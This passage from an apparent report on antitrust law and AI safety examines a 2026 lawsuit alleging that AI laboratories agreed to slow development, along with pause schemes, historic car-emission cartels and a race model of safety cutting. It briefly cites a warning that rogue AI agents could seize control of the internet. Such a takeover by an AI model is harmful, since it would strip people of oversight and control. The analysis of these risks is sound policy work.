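A government's backing protects only particular conduct, so a company that obeyed an order to cut training could still be liable for a price agreement made at the same meeting. The vitamin C exporters avoided liability because the court found that Chinese law required the price-fixing itself.

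The uncovered companies can also be liable for the others' share, because American law makes cartel members jointly liable for the whole overcharge and a member that pays cannot make the rest contribute. If each of the five overcharged American customers by $40 million, the total would be $200 million, tripled to $600 million. If plaintiffs could collect only from the fifth licensee, it could owe 15 times what it gained. That gives it good reason to refuse to join the price agreement, or to ask its government for an order like the second company's. But it may avoid liability if a judge decides, as in the retailers' case, that the real agreement was between governments.

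### What the treaty could say

The drafters of an AI treaty could strengthen or remove most of these defences:

| Obstacle | Wording that would strengthen it | Wording that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the law | Customers may sue only where they bought | Customers in any member country may sue in any other |
| Sovereign immunity | State-owned licensees act as organs of their governments | Members waive immunity for themselves and their licensees in competition cases, including immunity of their assets from seizure |
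| Act of state | Limits on developers are sovereign decisions that no foreign court may review | Price-fixing and market division among licensees are unlawful, and national courts may rule on them |
| Compulsion | Members shall order licensees to coordinate their output and sales | No member may order a licensee to agree on prices or customers, and only published orders count |
| Comity | Only the treaty's council may settle disputes | Each member may apply its competition law to conduct that harms its customers |
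| Implied immunity | The treaty body supervises all dealings between licensees | Competition law applies in full except where the treaty lists an exception |

The waiver has to be explicit, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state does not give up its immunity by signing an agreement that does not mention a waiver. Without a separate waiver for assets, a customer could win a judgment and still struggle to collect it.

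A treaty rule against price-fixing would help overcome the act of state doctrine even if the treaty never mentioned the doctrine. In the 1964 case on which the Ninth Circuit relied, the Supreme Court reasoned that it is more appropriate for judges to decide a case when countries have agreed on the legal principle involved. The Fifth Circuit also distinguished the OPEC case from an earlier dispute over whaling quotas, in which judges only had to interpret American law and an international agreement.

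A treaty that limits training for safety reasons would need some of the strengthening wording, because licensees could not safely obey a limit if doing so exposed them to claims for triple damages. The drafters could require every member to turn the limit into a published national law with an expiry date, so that licensees would not have to negotiate it with each other. The same article could bar members from ordering anything about prices, customers or the release of models that had passed their safety tests.

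The treaty would also need different legal steps in the EU and the United States. In the EU, an international agreement ranks below the founding treaties, which ban cartels, so the drafters would have to fit any exemption within that ban's own exceptions, as the Commission did for IATA's fare conferences. In the United States, a treaty that the Senate approves can override an earlier statute, but only if courts can apply it directly. Otherwise, Congress must pass a law to carry it out. An agreement that the president signs alone generally cannot override the Sherman Act.

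## The 2026 plan for AI laboratories to slow down together, and the lawsuit against it

In September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly. The four companies are like the fifth licensee in the example above, because no treaty, statute or government order required them to slow down.

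### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors halted theirs.

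Anthropic set this condition because a developer that stopped alone would let another developer take the lead, possibly a less careful one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would too.

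In July senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that rogue AI agents working together might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He thought it would help if the government mediated talks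 between laboratories, or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Other industry leaders replied the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed his company to the outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.

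Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it began working to give people confidence in its safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

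### What the plaintiffs allege and concede

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on September 18. They make a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and they hope to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

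The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. In their account, Amodei made a public offer and his rivals publicly accepted it. Stan reports that they treat the waiver request as evidence that the companies saw their conduct as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The inference from the waiver request is weak, because companies also ask for legal clarity about conduct that turns out to be lawful. They would stop asking if courts treated each request as an admission.

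The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They had little choice on this last point, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The July statement asked for government action, so by itself it is poor evidence of an illegal agreement.

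The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they argue that it has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release. This might support an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm, but damages require an actual loss.

The loss they have in mind is a "quality-adjusted overcharge", in which the price stays the same but the product is worse than it would have been under competition. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and an agreement makes the model 10 percent less useful. The subscriber then pays $20 for $18 of service, a loss of $24 over a year. With damages tripled to $72 each, ten million subscribers could claim $720 million.

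Nobody can observe the model that competition would have produced, and the companies have other reasons to slow down. In September OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If OpenAI made that decision alone, the plaintiffs cannot recover for any delay it caused, and a jury would have to separate that delay from any delay the alleged agreement added.

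SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and invoke arbitration. On October 27, the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration usually makes customers bring their claims one at a time, and few would do that for $72. The judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the four had agreed to anything.

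### Did the companies agree to anything?

A company that slows down because it expects its rivals to do the same has not broken Section 1, which requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must state facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself.

A public proposal can still lead to an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded the same limits on cheap repeat showings. The distributors largely complied. The Court did not require proof that they had talked to each other, because each knew that the others had received the invitation and each would have lost business by complying alone. Amodei's essay was also an invitation to everyone at once, and the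 companies said that none of them wanted to slow down alone.

The cinema case differs because the distributors imposed specific limits, whereas none of the September replies set a pace, a date or a cap on training. The statement "Dario is right" endorses an opinion. Altman's one firm commitment was to let in outside evaluators, which does not by itself restrict output. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the laboratories' working group, which they say has met regularly since July, had discussed when to train or release models. If the court rejects the companies' attempts to have the case dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand the group's records.

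### Why safety is a weak defence

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to develop less, the court must decide whether to apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, or the per se rule, which condemns it outright. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually apply the per se rule to output restrictions.

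The Supreme Court made an exception in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. It applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers would find it harder to qualify for the exception, since each can make and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

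The strongest precedent against the safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition is good for the public, so courts could not consider whether it was too dangerous in a particular industry. Because the ruling concerned which justifications count under the rule of reason, a safety defence could fail even if the AI companies escaped the per se rule.

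The *Buist* plaintiffs follow this reasoning closely when they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News quotes them.

Felstead considers whether frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the harm would differ only in scale. A better distinction is that the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, whereas a pause could cover only models that had failed a test. A general promise to improve more slowly would be as broad as the engineers' ban.

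### Two arguments for a closer look

Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, courts apply the rule of reason to a limit on competition if it is a subordinate and reasonably necessary part of a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), a federal appeals court considered two retailers who built adjoining stores and promised not to sell certain goods that the other sold. Without that promise, they might not have agreed to build. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation makes businesses more productive.

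AI developers could make a similar argument about sharing test results. Suppose one laboratory finds that a training method gives models a dangerous ability to break into computer systems. Warning its rivals would also tell them how to get that ability, so the laboratory may want them to promise not to use the method until someone finds a safeguard. That promise makes the warning possible and covers only what the warning disclosed. A general promise to slow down does not support any other project, since slowing down is its whole purpose.

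The other argument is that preventing a catastrophe supports competition, because a disaster could destroy the market along with much else. Whether customers would gain depends on the odds. Suppose they get 100 units of value from AI each year, and *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster that ends the market. If customers discount the future at 5 percent a year, the market's total value to them is:

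100 × 1.05 / (0.05 + p)

Suppose also that an agreement to slow down halves *p* but makes each year's service worth 20 percent less.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Value without the agreement | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, cut to 1% | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| 10%, cut to 5% | 700 | 840 |

Customers lose from the agreement in the first case and gain in the second. A judge would need a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe to choose between them, and nobody has one. The calculation also leaves out deaths and any harm to people who are not customers. These are the main reasons for wanting a pause, but *Professional Engineers* would probably exclude them. The argument may be sound economics, but accepting it would require a court to make a decision that belongs to a legislature.

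### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett drew up the most developed plan for a coordinated pause in 2023. Under it, developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. None of them would publish related research. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

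Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test, notify each other and stop | Considerable, with a danger of per se treatment |
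| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to stop | Lower, though one firm's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation tells developers when to stop | None for conduct that the law requires |

The mutual auditor version formally separates the developers, but each would sign because it expected the others to sign, as in the cinema case. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and tests that leave no discretion would give the developers a respectable argument for the rule of reason. They would still have to defend the pause itself.

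Among the three versions that need no new law, voluntary pausing carries the least legal risk but is also the least likely to work, for the reason Anthropic gave in June. The pausing agreement and the mutual auditor have to solve the problems that a cartel has to solve, because each developer gains by continuing while its rivals stop. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also establish the existence and terms of an agreement:

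| Feature | Why the pause needs it | What it shows a court |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No developer will stop unless the others promise to | Competitors made an agreement, on these terms |
| Notice | Developers must know when a rival's model has failed | Competitors shared plans and acted on them |
| Verification | Each must be able to check that the others have stopped | Each relied on the others to comply |
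| Penalties | Continuing in secret would otherwise pay | The promises were meant to bind |

Some of these features would help the developers if a court applied the rule of reason. Written triggers and an end date would show that the pause went no further than the danger required, and an auditor's records would show that developers did not use the pause to discuss prices. But a laboratory's lawyers have to plan for the possibility that the court applies the per se rule and does not consider this evidence.

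OpenAI's charter contains an early promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would probably need a rival's consent to assist it, and that under the charter the two would work out the details together. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement. He also notes that the charter does not define which projects qualify, so the clause may never take effect.

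Most cooperation on safety does not restrict output. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and either could have kept selling its models whatever the results. Laboratories can also share accident reports or develop common tests. The waiver Amodei requested for "conversations" would fit this kind of work but would not protect a promise to develop less.

### Exemption, guidance or refusal

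AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Supporters also tried to add protection for safety cooperation to the annual defence bill. Schnabel and Crane are among those who favour an exemption or a safe harbour, a rule that protects conduct that meets listed conditions. One proposal would require the companies to publish model weights in return.

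The case for a safe harbour is that fear of litigation discourages even lawful cooperation. Felstead asks how a laboratory's chief lawyer would view a pause that might be upheld after years of litigation, with triple damages at stake and state attorneys general free to bring their own cases. He favours a narrow mechanism for safety coordination rather than a general exemption for the companies, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion.

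The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives Congress a partial model. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits ventures that notify the government to paying actual rather than triple damages. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' other research, so protecting a pause would need new wording. The Defense Production Act is a closer fit. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, if the attorney general first finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The president could use it without a new law, but only by treating the danger as serious. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump has called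 the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

A more cautious group, including much of a panel at the US Chamber of Commerce, wants only guidance. The Justice Department has offered the companies meetings. Until 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines, issued in 2000, on how they judged collaborations among competitors. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead would like new guidelines to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

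Guidance would help with the many kinds of cooperation that are probably already lawful. It would help much less with a pause, because the agencies can promise only what they will do and cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. *Buist* is a private lawsuit. A promise also depends on who holds office. The Antitrust Division's head stepped down in February 2026, and the president named a successor only in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

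Opponents of an exemption think the companies would use it to protect themselves from competition. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had earlier warned about safety rules that serve as moats. Senator Josh Hawley, the critics Hanley and Rao, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, also oppose an exemption. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the *Buist* plaintiffs, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He shares the fear the companies cite, but concludes that they are the wrong people to manage the danger.

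Amodei's essay gives the plan's opponents some support. According to Levine, the plaintiffs allege that Amodei promised the companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies will adopt a safety measure only if they can afford it, but a cartel also lets its members restrict output without losing customers to each other. Tom's Hardware reports that the essay also mentioned a desire to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

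Refusing an exemption is easier to defend if the government is willing to regulate. The plaintiffs' position is coherent because they would let companies slow down individually and let public authorities require everyone to slow down. The Trump administration has rejected the exemption and also declined to regulate AI on a large scale. Laboratories can then only pause voluntarily, and they have little reason to do so if they expect their rivals to continue. The policy makes sense if the danger is small, as the administration appears to believe.

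### What a licence would change

The legal problem largely disappears if a law requires developers to stop. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a binding legal mandate "is plainly not a conspiracy", but also the least likely in the near term. Under an international licence, governments would set the trigger, each member would write it into national law, and each licensee would comply on its own, without having to promise the others anything. The regulator would handle notice, verification and penalties, so these would no longer be evidence of a private agreement.

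A licence would also extend the pause beyond American companies. Anthropic wanted laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. An American exemption would not bind Chinese developers or protect American ones from the European Commission, which fined car makers in 2021 for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhausts.

A court order could have a similar effect within one country. On November 12 a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Hindustan Times reports. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger. Most of these companies also face the lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down. If the nonprofits won, each company would be obeying a judge. A joint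 settlement in which all five chose the length of the pause would be riskier, because competitors would again have negotiated how much to produce.

The protection covers only what the law requires. If a treaty requires licensees to hold back for 60 days any model that fails a test, and they agree among themselves to wait 120, the first 60 days are compliance and the other 60 are a private output restriction. The same problem would arise if the treaty told licensees to work out a suitable pace together, or let them vote on when a pause should end. The regulator should therefore set the length of each pause itself. A licensee that thinks 60 days is too short could wait longer on its own, or ask the regulator in a published submission to lengthen the pause for everyone.

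## Car makers that agreed not to compete on cleaner exhausts

The *Buist* plaintiffs accuse AI developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Governments have brought two cases over a narrower kind of agreement, in which car makers allegedly used their cooperation on exhaust controls to limit their efforts. The American case was settled in 1969 without a trial. The European one ended in 2021 with fines of €875 million, and the companies admitted taking part.

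### The American patent pool

By the early 1950s researchers had traced much of America's smog to cars. The car makers responded with a joint research programme, and on July 1, 1955 they signed an agreement to share their exhaust-control patents royalty-free. They also promised to exchange technical data. Through the committee that ran the programme, they agreed not to publish development data or offer a new device to the public unless all of them consented, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

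Free sharing let every company fit the best device that any of them had found, but it left the inventor with no royalties and no head start. Drivers had little reason to pay extra for a device, because fitting one to a single car makes no noticeable difference to the air its owner breathes. A company's main reason to hurry was the risk that a competitor would install a device first and show regulators that it could be done, and the consent rule removed that risk.

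The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It alleged a conspiracy lasting from 1953 to 1969, according to Pop History Dig, a history website. Time's *Autos* describes two of the alleged delays:

- One device, which cost buyers $5 to $10, fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. All cars had it from the 1963 models onward. The department said the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait.
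- Executives had said it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust devices on all 1966 models. The department said they gave way only because companies outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

The outside companies had this effect because California required exhaust controls on new cars once it had certified at least two working devices. The department also accused the car makers of using their agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. The car makers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work that the government claimed to want.

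### What no court decided

A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. Many states, counties and cities objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability that would support their own claims for triple damages. The companies refused to admit anything. Judge Jesse Curtis approved the decree in October 1969 in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), and the Supreme Court let it stand in March 1970.

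The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information on exhaust controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department tried to let parts of it lapse, but Curtis stopped this because the department had skipped the required public procedure. He then approved a revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It allowed joint research and joint statements to regulators, but still barred the companies from agreeing to delay a device, to restrict each other's installation dates, or to give up filing their own statements. They also had to grant royalty-free licenses to anyone who asked for the patents they had shared before the 1969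 decree.

States and cities sued for damages, and then for an order making the companies fit controls to cars they had already sold. In 1973 another judge, Manuel Real, assumed some agreement to delay, but the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay. He called the joint programme's results "less than spectacular" but dismissed the cases because he saw smog as a public nuisance and antitrust law as a protection for competition. An appeals court agreed. The plaintiffs had conceded that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

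No court therefore ever found that the companies had delayed anything. The dismissals matter for AI because, if developers agreed to skimp on safeguards, the worst harm might fall on people who had never bought the product, and American antitrust law might offer them no remedy.

### The size of a tank

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. Selective catalytic reduction removes much of the NOx by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more NOx, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated their tank sizes and the distance cars could drive between refills. They also exchanged assumptions about average AdBlue consumption, according to a letter from the European Commission's competition department, *Case AT.40178* (2021).

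Tank size and refill distance together limit how much NOx a car can remove from its exhaust. If a tank holds *T* litres of AdBlue and must last *R* thousand kilometres, the car can use at most *T/R* litres per thousand kilometres. Each litre removes a little over half a kilogram of NOx.

Suppose the companies agree on a 16-litre tank and 16,000 kilometres between refills, and an engine produces 0.70 grams of NOx per kilometre. The car can use 1 litre of exhaust-cleaning fluid per thousand kilometres, which removes about 0.54 grams of NOx per kilometre. That leaves 0.16 grams, just inside the EU's 2010 limit of 0.18 grams for new diesel models. A company that wanted to halve the remaining emissions would need a tank of about 18 litres for the same distance. The agreement rules this out, even if nobody mentions emissions.

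DieselNet reports that the Commission found the companies had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust more than the law required, which the Commission called "over-fulfilment". It treated the conduct as a restriction of competition by object, meaning the agreement was harmful enough by its nature that the Commission did not have to prove its effects.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, the most of the three, but paid nothing because it had disclosed the cartel (Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021)). The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical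 development, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*.

The Commission dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence (Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021)). It also did not decide whether the diesel cars met the legal emission standards. Economists who studied the case treat the agreement as a way of breaking those standards. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, modelled the European car market from 2007 to 2018 and found that companies can expect much lower penalties if they break an emission rule together than alone. One likely reason is that a regulator can spot one car that is dirtier than its competitors more easily than a group of equally dirty cars.

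The collusion benefited both the companies and car buyers, because a smaller tank costs less and leaves more boot space. An authority that counted only the effect on buyers would therefore have seen a benefit. But Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off, and even the low figure is nearly twice the fines. In a 2022 summary of the work, they suggested that American environmental law could add fines for joint behaviour. An AI safety regulator able to impose such fines could punish licensees for the kind of harm for which the smog plaintiffs could not recover damages.

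### How a minimum becomes a ceiling

Suppose three companies each sell 100 cars at a profit of €1,000 a car, and all of them just meet the legal minimum. Cleaning better costs €50 a car. A company that does so alone wins 20 customers from the other two, and a company that alone stays at the minimum loses 20. One company's profit is then:

| | Others stay at the minimum | Others clean better |
|---|---|---|
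| It stays at the minimum | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| It cleans better | €114,000 | €95,000 |

Each company earns more by cleaning exhaust better than the law requires, whatever the others do, so all three do it and each earns €95,000. If they promise each other to do only the legal minimum, each earns €100,000. No company then does more than the minimum, because none fears that another will outdo it.

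The law also makes such a promise easier to keep. The Phoebus cartel had to set its own 1,000-hour standard for light bulbs and test for it, but emission rules give car makers an exact public limit, and regulators check every model against it. Technical meetings can also help, because a company that sees its competitors' plans can spot a larger tank before the car goes on sale.

A ceiling can also weaken the next law, because regulators decide what to require partly by looking at what the best company already does. If no company exceeds the minimum, regulators have less evidence that a stricter minimum is feasible.

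All this assumes that customers care about cleaner exhausts. In the example, the only company to exceed the minimum must win at least six customers to increase its profit. If it would win fewer, every company would stay at the minimum even without an agreement, so stopping collusion would change nothing. The government would have to raise the minimum to get cleaner exhausts.

### Talks that raise the floor

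The Commission's competition department wrote to the companies on the day of the decision and listed eight kinds of technical talks that it saw no reason to investigate further:

| Subject of the talks | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Software for dosing the fluid | Each company set up the software for its own models |
| Focusing joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
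| A standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could require more |
| Quality standards for the fluid | Producers could make one product for all the cars |
| Warnings to refill the tank | Customers were unlikely to choose a car by its warnings |
| A refill network | The companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
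| A joint position on future laws | It could influence legislation but not coordinate sales |

The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but its reasons are fairly consistent. Cooperation helps when it raises the minimum that any company does and leaves each free to do more. Talks on matters that don't affect how well the car cleans its exhaust, such as the shape of a filler neck, are also harmless.

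Companies can still abuse an agreement that raises minimum standards. Cleaner technology may be too expensive for one company to adopt alone, and several countries now exempt some agreements with environmental aims from competition law. *Green antitrust conundrum* (Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov, 2024) models a regulator that does not know what the technology costs, so companies can use the exemption to fix prices higher than the technology requires. Under some conditions, the regulator does better by committing to investigate every such agreement than by deciding case by case. AI licensees could similarly overstate the cost of safety work, which outsiders would find hard to check.

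### Three agreements among AI licensees

A shared minimum test would usually raise the lowest safety standard among licensees. They would agree not to sell a model until it passed, and each could still test for other dangers or hold its own models to a stricter score, just as each car maker could demand more than the joint specifications for parts. The minimum would in effect become a maximum if licensees also agreed to run no other tests, or to publish only that a model had passed. If they published only passes, customers could not tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily. Each licensee should therefore be free to publish its scores, though not details that would help someone defeat a model's safeguards.

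The effect of a shared release date depends on what the licensees are releasing. If it is a new safeguard, a deadline for everyone to install it raises the minimum standard, but an agreement not to install it before a certain date holds back licensees that could do so sooner. The 1982 decree prohibited the car makers from making agreements of the second kind.

A minimum testing period for new models resembles a floor, because each developer may test for longer. It also delays sales to customers who would have bought a model sooner, as a joint pause does. The regulator should therefore again set the period, and not just ask whether an agreement raises the floor. A shared release date is worse than a minimum period, because a developer that finished its safety work early would gain nothing from doing so.

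A promise not to advertise better safety is the clearest ceiling of the three. Customers cannot easily see how safe a model is, so a developer that wants to attract them with better safety has to tell them about it. In the example above, a company that cleaned better but could not say so would win no customers and earn €95,000 instead of €100,000. The promise would therefore discourage improvement as effectively as an agreement not to improve. The 1955 arrangement had a similar effect, because no car maker could announce a device without the others' consent.

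Licensees might defend such a promise as a way to prevent exaggerated claims, which are a danger when customers cannot check them. A rule against false claims would address this danger and still allow true claims. The 1982 decree also required the car makers to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement that restricted publicity about their research on exhaust controls. An AI treaty could similarly require licensees to file agreements that restrict publicity about safety.

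## Whether firms with fewer rivals take more care: race models, banks, airlines and reactors

The car makers cleaned their exhausts less because they had agreed not to outdo each other. Among AI developers, many people who work on AI safety expect rivalry to reduce care. A developer that spends another three months testing a model may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so each developer tests less than it would alone.

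The strongest version of the argument that firms with fewer rivals take more care supports a licensing club with high profits. A developer with no rival close behind it loses little by waiting, and one with secure future profits has more to lose if an accident ends its licence. A single developer would also consider all the damage its haste could do to the industry, whereas one of ten would consider only its own loss. Antitrust law would then be protecting competition that endangers everyone, and high prices might be worth paying for the added safety.

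Nobody has tested whether AI developers take more care when they have fewer rivals. The evidence comes from economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions, and from older industries where competition changed while safety remained a concern.

### A race that the least careful team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the argument as a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

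Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

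If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams, *n*, and their enmity, *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
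|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows its lead is small will cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can also make the race safer. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (*μ* = 5), teams know only their own capability, and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

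These results depend on a single winner, whose AI is the only one that can cause a disaster, and on each team choosing its safety level once, without seeing or responding to what the others do. They also depend on enmity, *e*, which for a company is the share of its stake that it loses when a rival wins. It is close to 1 if the winner takes every customer, and lower if customers use several models. The game therefore supports both having fewer developers and making second place worth more.

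### How much the number of rivals matters

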